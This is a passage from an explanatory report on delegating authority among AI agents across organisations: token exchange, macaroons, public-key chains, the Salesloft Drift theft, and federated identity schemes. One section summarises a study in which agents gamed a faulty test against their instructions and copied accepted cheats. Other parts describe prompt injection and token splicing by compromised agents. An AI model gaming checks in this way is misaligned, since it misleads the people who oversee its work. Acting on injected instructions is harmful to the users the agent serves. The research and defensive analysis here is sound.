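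A bank that receives these records checks that the agent that received authority in each record is the one that delegated it in the next. The bank must also check that the permissions never grew. However, the draft lets a server leave the permissions out of a record, and then the bank has nothing earlier to compare with the final token's permissions. For policies written in an expressive language, deciding whether one is narrower than another can be very slow or even impossible in general. In that case, the draft lets the bank accept the server's signature as evidence that the server compared them, so the bank trusts the server's judgment, much as it does with plain Token Exchange.

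An online server can pause a delegation until the user approves it, which an offline token can't do. In the draft proposal by Liu and colleagues, the server can answer a delegation request with a message that Mara must approve it first. The flight agent then sends her to a page that shows the proposed delegation, and repeats its request once she agrees. Liu and colleagues suggest this step for a first delegation to an unfamiliar agent, for risky operations and for delegation to another trust domain.

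### Chain splicing

In February 2026, a report to the OAuth working group described a weakness in Token Exchange called delegation chain splicing. The server checks that the subject token and the actor token are each valid, but the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same task.

Suppose a compromised flight agent works for both Mara and a stranger, and only the stranger's errand brought in a particular booking agent. The flight agent sends the server Mara's subject token with the actor token from the stranger's errand. Both tokens are genuine, so the server issues a properly signed token recording a delegation from Mara's errand to that booking agent, even though the delegation never took place.

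The inner names don't decide access, so a false history mainly harms anyone who relies on it. An auditor would blame the wrong agent, and a service that counted the steps or looked for a human's approval would be using a false record.

The standard has an optional field in which a subject token can name who may act next. It doesn't fully close the gap, since it checks who the actor is and not where the actor's token came from. The proposed repairs follow three lines:

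- The server could be required to match the actor against the next agent named in the subject token.
- Each step's intended recipient could be required to match the next step's sender.
- Each server could sign a receipt for the step it handled, so that a later service can check the steps separately.

Naming the next agent in advance works better for fixed workflows than for agents that find their helpers as they work. An assistant that discovers a hotel agent halfway through the errand could go back to the server for a token addressed to that agent, but this would require another request. Matching recipients with senders doesn't help the server distinguish the two errands if the flight agent and the booking agent work together on both, because their names match in each.

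Several drafts specify parts of these repairs. An IETF draft on actor receipts links signed receipts into a chain, so a service doesn't have to trust the latest issuer's account of the earlier steps. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check a path across exchanges, which differ partly in how much of the path they disclose.

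### Macaroons

Offline methods let an agent pass on authority without contacting a server at each step. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes an early and simple one. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats. The service that issued the token allows a request only if the request satisfies every caveat.

The construction uses HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. Suppose the bank has a secret key K and issues a macaroon to the assistant. The caveats accumulate like this:

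```
t0 = HMAC(K,  "macaroon 4711")
t1 = HMAC(t0, "amount <= 900")
t2 = HMAC(t1, "amount <= 500")
t3 = HMAC(t2, "amount <= 450")
```

Each code is the key for the next line. The bank computes t0 and t1 and gives the assistant the identifier, the €900 caveat and t1. To bring in the flight agent, the assistant adds the €500 caveat, uses t1 to compute t2, and sends that agent the text with t2 in place of t1. The flight agent does the same with the €450 caveat and sends the booking agent the text with t3.

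If the booking agent deletes the text of the €450 caveat but leaves t3 in place, the bank recomputes the chain, gets t2 and finds that the codes don't match. To make them match, the booking agent would need t2, the key that produced t3, and nobody can recover an HMAC key from its output. Hacking Distributed (2014) describes a caveat as easy to add and impossible to remove. This guarantee depends on each agent sending only the newest code. If the flight agent also leaked t2, the booking agent could use the €500 version.

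To check a payment, the bank looks up K, repeats the calculation and compares the last code with the one it received. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, an engineering post on the hosting company Fly.io's site, shows this in about ten lines of code. The bank then tests the payment against every caveat.

If the flight agent tries to raise its limit by adding "amount <= 700", the bank doesn't reject the macaroon, because the chain of codes is valid. But the €500 caveat still applies, so a payment of €600 fails. The bank never has to compare a parent with a child, because a request must satisfy every condition and adding one can't allow more requests. Madden (2024) describes the same effect for deadlines when macaroons carry standard OAuth fields, where the token expires at the earliest time that any field sets.

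A caveat can also require proof from someone else, a feature that Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation. The assistant could add a caveat requiring Mara's employer to confirm that the trip is still going ahead. The booking agent would then have to get a fresh confirmation from the employer and send it with the payment request.

Macaroons have two weaknesses for an errand like Mara's. First, they are bearer tokens by default, so they work for whoever holds them. A plain macaroon doesn't record how many agents have held it, so the bank can't enforce her limit of two. Second, only someone with K can verify a macaroon, and anyone with K can also create one. If the bank gave the airline K to let it check Mara's limits itself, the airline could issue itself unlimited access to the bank's customers.

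Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier public-key systems could already do this, and say that macaroons are faster and easier to adopt. Even so, adoption has been modest. Madden notes that macaroons have no standard, and the Fly.io post describes them as more talked about than implemented.

### Public-key chains

With public-key signatures, the signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not produce one. Biscuit, a token format that builds on macaroons, uses these signatures, so a holder can restrict a token offline and any service with the right public key can check it. According to Niyikiza, Biscuit expresses its rules in a variant of Datalog, a logic language, so services need a logic engine to evaluate them. Niyikiza also notes that people commonly use Biscuits as bearer tokens and that the format has no built-in depth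 limit.

Attenuating Authorization Tokens, the design in Niyikiza's draft, are aimed specifically at chains of agents. Mara's payment would work like this:

1. The bank's authorization server signs a root token. It contains the assistant's public key, the permitted tools and limits, a depth of 0 and a maximum depth of 2.
2. The assistant writes a token for the flight agent. It has tighter limits, a depth of 1, the flight agent's public key and a hash of the root token. The assistant signs it with its own private key.
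3. The flight agent writes and signs a token for the booking agent in the same way.
4. The booking agent sends the bank all three tokens and a signed description of the payment it wants to make.
5. The bank checks the root token with the authorization server's public key. The root token contains the key for checking the second token, and the second contains the key for the third.

Nobody contacts the authorization server after step 1. The bank accepts the chain only if it satisfies six conditions, which the draft calls invariants.

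| Invariant | Rule | Example of what it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation authority | The holder of the parent signs the child | A stranger copies the assistant's token and writes a child token for itself |
| Depth | Depth rises by exactly one at each step, up to a maximum that no agent can raise | The booking agent recruits a helper |
| Lifetime | The child expires no later than the parent | The flight agent gives the booking agent until January |
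| Capability | The child's tools are a subset and its limits are at least as strict | The flight agent passes on €700 |
| Linkage | The child contains a hash of its exact parent | An agent attaches a token from one errand to another errand |
| Proof of possession | The agent making the request proves that it has the private key for the last token | A thief presents a copied chain |

The linkage rule guards against an offline attack similar to splicing. Suppose Mara has also asked for a trip in May, and the flight agent holds a token for each trip that lets it pay the airline from her account. The flight agent signs both sets of child tokens with the same key. Without the hash, someone could present the booking agent's March token as the child of the May token, and the signatures, limits and depth might all pass the checks. The booking agent would gain no extra power, but the payment would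 be tied to the wrong trip and might go through even if Mara had cancelled the March trip.

Under the capability rule, once a token restricts any argument of a tool, a request must include exactly the arguments the token lists. If the assistant's token restricts the payee and the amount, a child token must restrict those two arguments and no others. Dropping the payee would remove a limit, and adding a third argument, such as a tip, would describe requests that the parent doesn't allow.

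Most of the invariants rely on well-tested cryptography, but Niyikiza describes the capability comparison as new, and its formal verification is unfinished in the draft. An automated search found no counterexamples with up to eight constraints and eight values, but this doesn't prove that the comparison rules are sound for tokens of every size.

### Proof of possession

Token theft matters more with agents than with most programs, because agents' tokens can end up in places that other software can read. According to Niyikiza, these places include the text given to the model, tool results and messages between agents. Anyone who copies a bearer token from one of them can use it.

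Under proof of possession, the token contains the holder's public key, and the holder signs every request with the matching private key. In Niyikiza's design, the signature covers the token's identifier, the tool, all the arguments and the time. A thief who copied the booking agent's tokens couldn't sign a payment without the private key, and if they also copied a signed request for €420, they couldn't change it to €450.

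The thief could still resend the same request for about a minute, because the draft recommends accepting signatures up to 30 seconds old or 30 seconds ahead of the bank's clock. Repeating a fare lookup is harmless, but repeating a ticket purchase is not, so the bank has to remember which signed payment requests it has already accepted. If several services accept the same tokens, the signature should also identify the intended service, or a request captured at one might work at another.

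OAuth already has a standard for this, called DPoP. A DPoP signature covers the type of web request and the web address it goes to, which is usually enough to stop a thief from using a stolen token. In Niyikiza's scheme, the signature also covers the request's arguments, because requests to pay different amounts can go to the same web address. Neither method helps if the thief obtains the private key.

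### How the drafts differ

Asor's Agent Delegation Chain resembles Niyikiza's design, and Asor intends the two to converge. Both link tokens with hashes, compare each child token with its parent and refuse any type of limit they don't recognise. Asor's draft uses DPoP for proof of possession. It also lets a child token add limits that its parent lacked. For example, a flight agent could add a maximum number of payments, whereas Niyikiza's rule might reject the token.

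| | Niyikiza | Asor | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the new grant | The delegating agent | The delegating agent, or a server if the deployment has one | The authorization server |
| Who signs it | The delegating agent | The draft specifies the key only for the first token | The server, and preferably the delegating agent too |
| What the bank can check for itself | Tools and argument limits at every link | Operations and limits at every link | Permissions, if the records include them |

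The gap in Asor's column could be serious. The bank must check the first token against a key it already trusts and check a signature on every later token, but the verification steps don't specify who must sign the later tokens. A thief could copy the assistant's token, write a child token with the correct hash and lower limits, put the thief's own public key in it and sign it. If the bank accepts any valid signature, the thief has a working grant and can prove possession of its key. Niyikiza's delegation-authority rule blocks this by requiring the holder of the parent token to sign the child. A bank that implemented Asor's draft would need to add a similar rule.

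### Online or offline?

| | Token Exchange | Macaroons | Attenuating Authorization Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for each new agent | One request to the authorization server | None | None |
| If the authorization server is down | Agents can't obtain new grants | Agents can still narrow a macaroon they hold | Agents can still narrow a token, and services can still check it |
| Who can check that authority has not grown | The authorization server | The service that issued the macaroon | Any service with the root issuer's public key |
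| A stolen token | Works for the thief unless it is bound to a key | Works for the thief within its caveats | Does not work without the private key |

For Mara's trip, the delay hardly matters because two extra server requests take far less time than a language model needs to compare flights. It matters more when an agent calls dozens of tools in quick succession, each through a different helper, or when the network connection is unreliable. Offline chains, however, can be large. One token typically takes up 1–4 KB, and many web servers reject request headers of more than 4–8 KB, so a chain of two or more tokens often has to be sent in the request body.

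A better reason to choose the offline method here is that the assistant, the flight agent and the bank belong to different companies. A public-key chain lets the bank confirm that each step narrowed the grant correctly without trusting the flight agent or contacting anyone, whereas Token Exchange requires the bank to trust the server to have narrowed it correctly every time.

This method reduces privacy. Niyikiza's tokens are signed but not encrypted, and every agent in the chain needs all the tokens that came before its own. So the booking agent can read that Mara is willing to spend €900 on the whole trip and €500 on the flight, which is useful to a company that sells tickets. An online server could instead give the booking agent a token that mentions only the €450.

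An online server also has current information, so it can refuse a grant that Mara has just withdrawn, while a bank that checks a chain offline may not have received notice of the withdrawal yet. Asor treats the two methods as parts of one design, because hashes and limits inside the token let an offline bank reconstruct the information a server on the path would already have. It might be sensible to use an online server for risky steps, such as bringing in an unfamiliar company, and offline tokens for routine ones.

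### What narrowing cannot show

A valid chain proves that the booking agent had authority to spend €450 on a flight with this airline, but not that it used that authority for Mara's benefit. The agent could buy her a €440 ticket with a nine-hour stopover when a direct flight cost €300, and every signature and limit check would pass. The comparison of fields leaves out purpose because two matching "work travel" labels don't show why an agent picked a particular flight.

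Niyikiza acknowledges that the tokens don't control which permitted requests an agent makes, in what order or how often. The list of payees stops a prompt injection from sending €450 to a stranger, but if the injection tells the booking agent to buy the airline's worst flight, the bank has no reason to refuse the payment. A narrower token would leave less room for such mistakes, but one that specified the exact flight would leave the agent nothing to decide.

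An attacker can also exploit narrowing. A compromised flight agent could give the booking agent a grant that covers only one overpriced fare. The grant would be valid because its one-item list is a subset of the parent grant's list, but the booking agent could then buy only the fare the attacker chose.

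## Why federate instead of placing every agent under one authority?

Mara's bank has to check grants written by companies it may never have dealt with, in formats with different rules for counting delegation steps. Much of this work would disappear if one company issued every grant, ruled on every action and kept the only log. The bank, the airline, the marketplace and the calendar service would then all have to accept that company's decisions as final. Different organisations could still own and run the agents, because "one authority" here refers to who grants and checks permission.

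### The case for one authority

The standard advice within a company is to place all agents under one authority. South recommends that services use a dedicated server for authorization decisions instead of each implementing its own logic. Administrators can then set one policy for every agent, and employees see fewer permission prompts because the policy covers many tools at once. A single policy would also settle questions on which two banks might disagree, such as whether a booking fee counts toward a spending limit.

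One authority could monitor everything. When an errand crosses organisations, none of them sees the whole delegation chain, as Reece (2026) points out in the Internet-Draft *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*. If Mara ended up with two hotel rooms, an investigator would have to collect records from the assistant's company, the marketplace and the bank, fit them together, and check that nobody had altered them.

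Approvals are easier to handle centrally too. Mara's envelope requires her fresh approval for any change to a booking. Within one trust domain, a shared authorization server can hold the request until she answers. Across several domains, according to Reece, it is hard to ensure simultaneously that every agent along the way keeps the approval requirement, that her answer applies to the exact change requested, and that the airline can verify her answer.

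A single authority also means fewer parties to trust. Software can fetch an unknown company's public key, but somebody still has to check that the key belongs to that company and not to an impostor with a similar name. Reece argues that this check is needed however the keys are delivered. Under one authority, each company would be checked once, while a federation needs a new check whenever companies with no earlier link want to deal with each other, although they can reuse the result afterwards.

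Finally, one server could withdraw a grant everywhere, and Mara would know which company to complain to if something went wrong.

### The case for federation

South doubts that any company could serve as the single authority for every agent. In one of South's examples, a financial advice agent collects data from a person's bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single identity provider can be the source of truth about both identity and authorization for all three. Reece adds that a shared identity provider or policy store only works for companies that have joined it in advance, and an assistant may need to use a marketplace that hasn't joined.

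Both points are about the present. A large enough company might eventually sign up most banks and airlines, so federation needs more justification than the fact that no company has done this yet.

A stronger argument is that each organisation has decisions it can't hand over. Reece distinguishes whether an agent may perform a kind of action from whether the person it acts for is entitled to the particular resource. An outside authority could confirm that Mara's assistant may make payments, but it's her bank that knows whether she owns the account. The bank may also require a human to approve payments above a certain size, and it has legal duties, such as checking for money laundering, that another company's approval wouldn't fulfil.

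Privacy is another reason. Reece notes that if the bank has to contact the issuer of a grant before each payment, the issuer learns when and where the agent uses its authority. An authority that ruled on all of Mara's errands would learn where she banks, where she travels and perhaps which doctors she sees. South makes the same point about audit trails, which let someone trace an action but also build a profile of a person across many services. Complete monitoring is part of the appeal of a single authority, but it is also a good reason to avoid one. Federation gives only partial protection, though, since the company that runs Mara's assistant may see most of her errands anyway.

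Central checks also create a shared point of failure. If every service needs an answer from the same server, an outage there stops every errand. An attacker who gains control of that server might be able to act for everyone.

The last argument is that people should be able to leave a provider. South warns that vendors could build proprietary identity systems for agents, and argues that the network must not become a walled garden. If Mara's grants worked only inside one company's system, she would have to set up her access to every service again when she changed assistants.

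### The Salesloft Drift theft

A theft in August 2025 shows what can happen when one company stores credentials for many others. Customers of Drift, an AI chatbot owned by Salesloft, gave it OAuth tokens so it could use their accounts at other services, especially Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. According to The Record's *Salesloft*, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June, later got into Drift's cloud systems, and stole the customers' tokens.

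*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker then used the tokens to export data from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts. The theft began as early as 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The attacker also searched the stolen data for passwords and access keys to other systems. Larsen, an analyst at Google, told The Record that there were at least 700 victims. Salesloft gave no number, according to SecurityWeek.

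Each victim of the theft had its own Salesforce account and had chosen to connect Drift to it, so authority was formally spread over hundreds of organisations. But Drift's systems held working credentials for all of them, so a single break-in was enough to reach their accounts without exploiting a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

This counts against pooling credentials, which can happen under either arrangement. A single authority for all agents would be an even more valuable target than Drift. But a federation would have the same weakness if the company behind Mara's assistant kept tokens for all its users' bank accounts in one place. Binding the tokens to private keys would help only if the company stored the keys elsewhere.

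Narrow access did limit some of the damage. The attacker used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but could reach only accounts specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same companies. Hackread's *Salesloft Drift Breach Traced to GitHub Compromise and Stolen OAuth Tokens* reports that the technical separation between Drift's and Salesloft's platforms also helped contain the attack.

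Central control made the response easier. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token for Salesforce, without waiting for each customer to act. The revocation came 12 days after the earliest known theft and couldn't recover the stolen data. Customers also had to identify and replace any passwords or keys that the attacker might have found in their records.

### Federations that became concentrated

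A federation can become concentrated again without any change to its rules, as email has. Any organisation can run a mail server and exchange messages with all the others, but fewer and fewer do. Berezin, writing for RIPE Labs, a site about how the internet operates, found that of the domains in the top million that receive email, 44.6% ran their own mail server in 2016. By July 2026 the figure was 22.4%, while Google handled mail for 21.8% and Microsoft for 16.8%. The next largest named provider had 1.9%.

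These figures count domains, so a one-person firm counts as much as a bank, and they don't show how many messages each provider carries. The trend toward centralization is still clear. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues observe in *Who's Got Your Mail?* that such centralization can bring both economies of scale and a shared risk of failure.

Federated login, which lets people sign in to one website with an account from another company, is closer to what agents do. *SSO-Monitor* (2023) surveyed the 10,000 most popular websites in the summer of 2022 and found 1,632 that accepted logins from Google, Facebook or Apple. Of these, 86% accepted Google logins, 70% Facebook and 29% Apple. The survey covered only these three providers, so it doesn't measure how common smaller ones were.

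Of those sites, 64% accepted more than one of the three, but having a choice doesn't necessarily spread people across providers. In a study of 200 people, *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information on Web Single Sign-On Login Decisions* (2023), 110 preferred to log in through another company, and 89 of those picked Google. A common reason was that they were already signed in to Google for something else. Some participants thought separate accounts were safer because a break-in at one wouldn't affect another. After seeing what permissions each provider's login involved, participants who changed their minds tended to move toward more private options.

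Websites that depend on an outside provider for sign-in also can't see how well it protects them. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) studied the 100,000 most popular sites and found that support for passkeys, which replace passwords with cryptographic keys, came mostly through outside providers. When someone signs in through Google, the site receives a token and can't tell whether the person used a passkey or a weak password.

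Agent networks may well become concentrated too. The company that runs Mara's assistant already has her instructions and history, so it would be convenient to let it hold her grants as well. But even a concentrated federation lets users leave their provider. A company that gets its email from Google can move to another provider, or run its own server, and still write to everyone it wrote to before.

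### Does central coordination work better?

Several kinds of evidence about "centralised" and "decentralised" agents concern how agents should divide up work, which is a different question from whether to place them under one authority. The largest comparison discussed here, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. It used nine models from three developers and six sets of tasks, and kept the tools, prompts and computing budget constant.

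In a centralised team, a lead agent gave work to the others and combined their results. In a decentralised team, all the agents exchanged messages and debated until they agreed. The table shows average success on five of the six sets of tasks.

| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
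| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |

On the sixth, which consisted of command-line work, centralised teams succeeded 27.8% of the time and single agents 34.4%.

Neither kind of team was better overall, and the type of task mattered far more than the kind of team. Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can work on at the same time, such as regulatory news and company filings. Making an object in Minecraft requires a few steps in order, so the teams used much of their budget on messages to each other. The small gap on software repair is weak evidence because each combination attempted only 20 problems.

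The study's figures for "error amplification" give less support to central control than they seem to. They were 4.4 for centralised teams, 7.8 for decentralised ones and 17.2 for teams whose members worked separately and whose answers nobody compared. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents generated, not how often teams failed compared with a single agent. Measured by finished tasks, teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. Error amplification also had no statistically significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams.

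More importantly, the study didn't test authority, because the agents in each team had the same tools and none belonged to an organisation that could refuse another's request. The results might help a developer decide whether to appoint a lead agent, but they don't help Mara's bank decide whose grants to accept. A federated errand can also have a lead agent. Mara's assistant divides the trip between the flight agent and the hotel agent, but it can't overrule the bank.

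### Cheating that spreads between agents

Connected agents can pick up bad behaviour from one another, which matters whether they are federated or under one authority. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They could submit honest code anyway or report the faulty test, but their instructions forbade them to write code designed to get past it.

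When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which marked code as "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and the effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

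In the experiments, one automatic check wrongly approved a trick, and the whole team could see the approval label. A central authority that made the same mistake could mislead many more agents, if they could see its label. It could also announce a correction, but this only partly worked when tested. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Better checking wasn't enough either. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help, which a central operator could easily do.

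Removing the central label doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and nothing was marked as accepted. One agent in each network cheated from the start. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But nobody cheated on the second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

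A federation would block this kind of spread only where organisations keep their agents' work apart. If the marketplace's hotel agent never sees how a rival's agent gets past a check, it can't copy the method. But agents in a federation work together, so some will read each other's messages and results. A federation is more likely than a single authority to contain different models, some of which may resist copying. Vaid didn't test that, and ran every agent in the study under one experimenter's control.

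Warnings about cheating need to spread quickly under both arrangements. After an honest agent warned its team about a cheat, 20% of agents still cheated if nobody had marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if the record already marked it as accepted. One authority could warn everyone at once, whereas separate companies would need to agree beforehand on how to pass warnings along. Mara's envelope would limit the harm a copied cheat could do to her, but it wouldn't stop agents from copying cheats that stay within her limits.

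### Central inside, federated between

The two arrangements combine easily. Each organisation can run one central policy for its own systems and accept outside grants under agreed rules. Mara's bank would have one set of rules for all its accounts, and the airline would have one set for all its bookings, but neither would control the other. Card payments already work roughly like this. Shops and banks follow common rules, and the customer's bank approves or declines the payment.

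South describes a version for employers. An employee's agent gets a statement of identity from the company's identity provider and exchanges it for a token at an outside service. The employer can decide centrally which services its agents may use, while the outside service keeps control of its data. This might suit a work trip like Mara's, but her employer would learn more about her bookings than she might want it to know about a private holiday.

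It also helps to consider separately the jobs that one authority would combine: writing the rules, issuing grants, checking actions, keeping records and announcing withdrawals. The same company needn't do them all. After the Drift theft, it seems wise to share rules and notices of withdrawn grants, but not credentials. A shared log is harder to judge because a thief couldn't spend money with it, but it would contain the profile of Mara's life that federation is meant to prevent.

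*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) draws on research about human organisations, which holds that no structure is best in every situation. The paper suggests that stable conditions allow fixed, hierarchical checks, while uncertain ones call for more flexible coordination, with people stepping in when needed. It also notes that negotiating with and monitoring an outside party takes resources, so an agent may choose a helper whose abilities it knows completely over an unfamiliar one that would do the job better. Together with the evidence above, this suggests the following conditions.

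| | One authority suits | Federation suits |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | One organisation owns the data and the money | Several organisations own them |
| Partners | Few, and known in advance | Many, and some found during the task |
| Legal duties | One organisation can meet them all | Each organisation has its own |
| Records | Combining them reveals little about anyone | Combining them reveals a person's private life |
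| Failure | Work can stop until the authority recovers | Other work must go on |

Most of these conditions favor federation for Mara's trip, because the airline, the marketplace and the bank own different things and have different duties. The €900 total is an exception because neither the airline nor the marketplace sees both purchases, so someone else has to add them up. Her bank can do this, since both payments come from the same account, but only if it treats the flight and the hotel as parts of one grant.

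## How does one organisation recognise authority granted in another?

Mara's assistant asks the airline's flight agent to book a €420 return flight. The airline doesn't run the assistant and didn't grant its authority, so it has to establish five things before the flight agent acts.

| Question | What can happen if the airline gets it wrong |
|---|---|
| Which agent is calling? | A stranger's program books in the assistant's name |
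| Who operates it? | The airline has nobody to contact when the agent malfunctions |
| Whom does it act for? | Another customer pays for Mara's flight |
| What did she grant? | The assistant buys a ticket she can't afford |
| Does the grant still hold? | The airline sells her a seat after she has called off the trip |

The airline can answer these questions about its own staff from its own records, but to answer them about Mara's assistant it needs statements from other organisations. The main designs differ in who makes those statements and how much they cover.

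### Identity chaining

Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe a general way to carry a person's identity and permissions from one trust domain to another. It builds on Token Exchange. Suppose the airline already accepts the public key of the assistant's company, and the assistant holds a token from that company for Mara's errand. The booking then goes like this:

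1. The assistant finds the airline's authorization server, for example from a description that the flight agent publishes.
2. It sends its token to its own company's authorization server and asks for something the airline will accept.
3. The company's server signs a short statement that names Mara, lists the relevant permissions and is addressed to the airline's server. In the draft's example, the statement expires after 60 seconds.
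4. The assistant presents the statement to the airline's authorization server.
5. That server checks the signature and the address, works out who Mara is, and issues an access token of its own.
6. The assistant uses the access token to book through the flight agent.

The airline still makes the final decision on access, because only its own server issues tokens for its systems. But it relies on the company's server for almost all its information about the request. An attacker who controlled the company's server could sign statements about any customer the two companies share.

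The two companies may also know Mara by different names, such as an email address at one and a passenger number at the other. Either server can translate the name, and the airline's server must refuse the request if it can't identify her. If a server translated her name into another passenger's number by mistake, the access token would show no sign of the error.

The assistant has to ask its company for each statement, so the company learns which airline Mara is dealing with and when. The airline learns only what the company includes in the statement. In one of the draft's examples, a bank tells a payment company a customer's transaction limit but not the account type. The assistant's company could similarly leave out Mara's calendar permission and the €900 total.

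The draft also recommends addressing each statement to a single server. Otherwise the airline could present Mara's statement to a hotel chain that was also on the list and get a token there. The airline shouldn't issue refresh tokens, which let an application renew its access without starting again, because the assistant could then keep booking after Mara had withdrawn its access at her end. The statement is a bearer token by default, so the airline should accept each one only once or check who is presenting it.

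### An identity provider that both sides already trust

Identity chaining assumes that the airline trusts the assistant's company but doesn't explain where that trust comes from. On a work trip, Mara's employer can provide it. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) adapts identity chaining to cases where both applications already let people sign in through the same identity provider. The draft is usually called ID-JAG, and the identity company Okta markets it as Cross App Access.

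For Mara, this would work if the assistant and the airline's corporate booking site both accepted her employer's sign-in:

1. Mara signs in to the assistant through her employer's identity provider, which gives the assistant a signed statement of who she is.
2. The assistant sends that statement back to the provider and asks for an ID-JAG addressed to the airline.
3. The provider checks whether the employer lets this assistant use this airline. If so, it signs an ID-JAG that identifies Mara and the assistant's account as an application at the airline.
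4. The airline's authorization server checks the ID-JAG, applies its own rules and issues an access token, which may allow less than the assistant asked for.
5. The assistant makes the booking with that token.

Mara never sees a consent screen at the airline, because her employer has already approved the access. This reduces prompts, but the airline has evidence only of the employer's policy, not of anything Mara approved for this trip. The ID-JAG can optionally carry structured limits, such as her maximum price.

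The design is weakest at identifying which agent is calling. An ID-JAG identifies the application, and Parecki and colleagues point out that this is no substitute for identifying the agent that acts. An optional field can identify the agent, but the draft doesn't define how to check it. Parecki and colleagues warn that an application might combine Mara's genuine statement with an unrelated agent's token and so overstate that agent's authority. This is similar to the chain-splicing problem in Token Exchange.

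An ID-JAG also works at only one authorization server. If the flight agent needed a booking agent at another company, it would need a new ID-JAG from a provider that company trusts for sign-in. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a short-lived token that carries evidence of the earlier delegations into the request for a new ID-JAG, so the user doesn't have to sign in again. The proposed token is still mainly for use between applications that share one identity provider.

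The airline has to trust the employer's sign-in provider. Under ordinary OAuth, two applications connect directly, and the provider doesn't see the connection. With an ID-JAG, the employer can see, through the provider, every service the assistant tries to access on Mara's behalf, and many employers want this visibility.

The design has spread fastest among workplace tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, now has a stable extension based on this design. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, Anthropic has added it to Claude, and services such as Asana, Atlassian and Figma accept it. Without the extension, each employee has to authorise each service separately and can accidentally connect a personal account to a work tool. The early adopters listed include no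 airline, bank or hotel marketplace, so the list offers little evidence about errands like Mara's.

### OpenID Federation

Suppose the airline has no agreement with the assistant's company and shares no identity provider with it. The two might still belong to the same federation. *OpenID Federation 1.0* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a standard published in final form in February, covers groups too large for every pair of members to sign an agreement. In these groups, a third party called a trust anchor vouches for the members, either directly or through intermediaries.

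Imagine that a travel industry body is the trust anchor and that it has authorised a national association of software companies to admit members. The airline checks the assistant's company as follows:

1. It downloads a description that the company has written and signed, which contains the company's public key and names the association.
2. It asks the association for a signed statement about the company. The statement confirms the company's key.
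3. It asks the travel body for a signed statement about the association.
4. It checks each signature with the key confirmed one level up, until it reaches the travel body's key, which it already has.

The result is a trust chain. Authlete, which makes software for OAuth services, explains that the check runs in both directions. The assistant's company can avoid sending Mara's details to an impostor by checking that a chain links the airline to a trust anchor the company accepts.

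The airline must trust the travel body and every intermediary on the path, since a careless association could admit a fraudulent company. The association may notice that the airline is asking about one of its members, but it learns nothing about Mara, because a trust chain contains no information about her or her grant. The airline can use the chain to identify the assistant's operator, but it still needs something like identity chaining to learn about Mara and her grant. The trust chain can supply the key that identity chaining requires.

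Federations of this size already exist for human users. eduGAIN, which connects research and education networks worldwide, has more than 10,000 identity and service providers, according to the UK federation. It runs on an older sign-in standard and began a pilot of OpenID Federation in July 2025. Universities are unusually easy to federate, though, because each country already had an academic network that could decide which institutions qualified. It's less clear who would decide which companies may run shopping assistants.

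### SPIFFE federation

SPIFFE is an open standard for giving names and credentials to running software, or workloads. It identifies the calling program more precisely than the designs above. The assistant might be named `spiffe://assistant.example/travel-booker`, where `assistant.example` is the trust domain and `travel-booker` identifies the program. Its company issues it a short-lived certificate with that name.

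To federate, the airline's administrators register the company's trust domain and the address where it publishes its public keys. The airline's software downloads those keys and refreshes them regularly. When the assistant connects, it presents its certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. The airline then checks the certificate against the company's keys.

The airline must trust the company to give each certificate to the right program. The airline learns the program's name, which may reveal a little about how the company organises its systems, but learns nothing about Mara. A valid certificate therefore doesn't entitle the assistant to book anything for her. SPIFFE also requires an administrator to set up each relationship beforehand, which is reasonable for a few regular partners but not for every assistant a passenger might use.

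### Verifiable credentials

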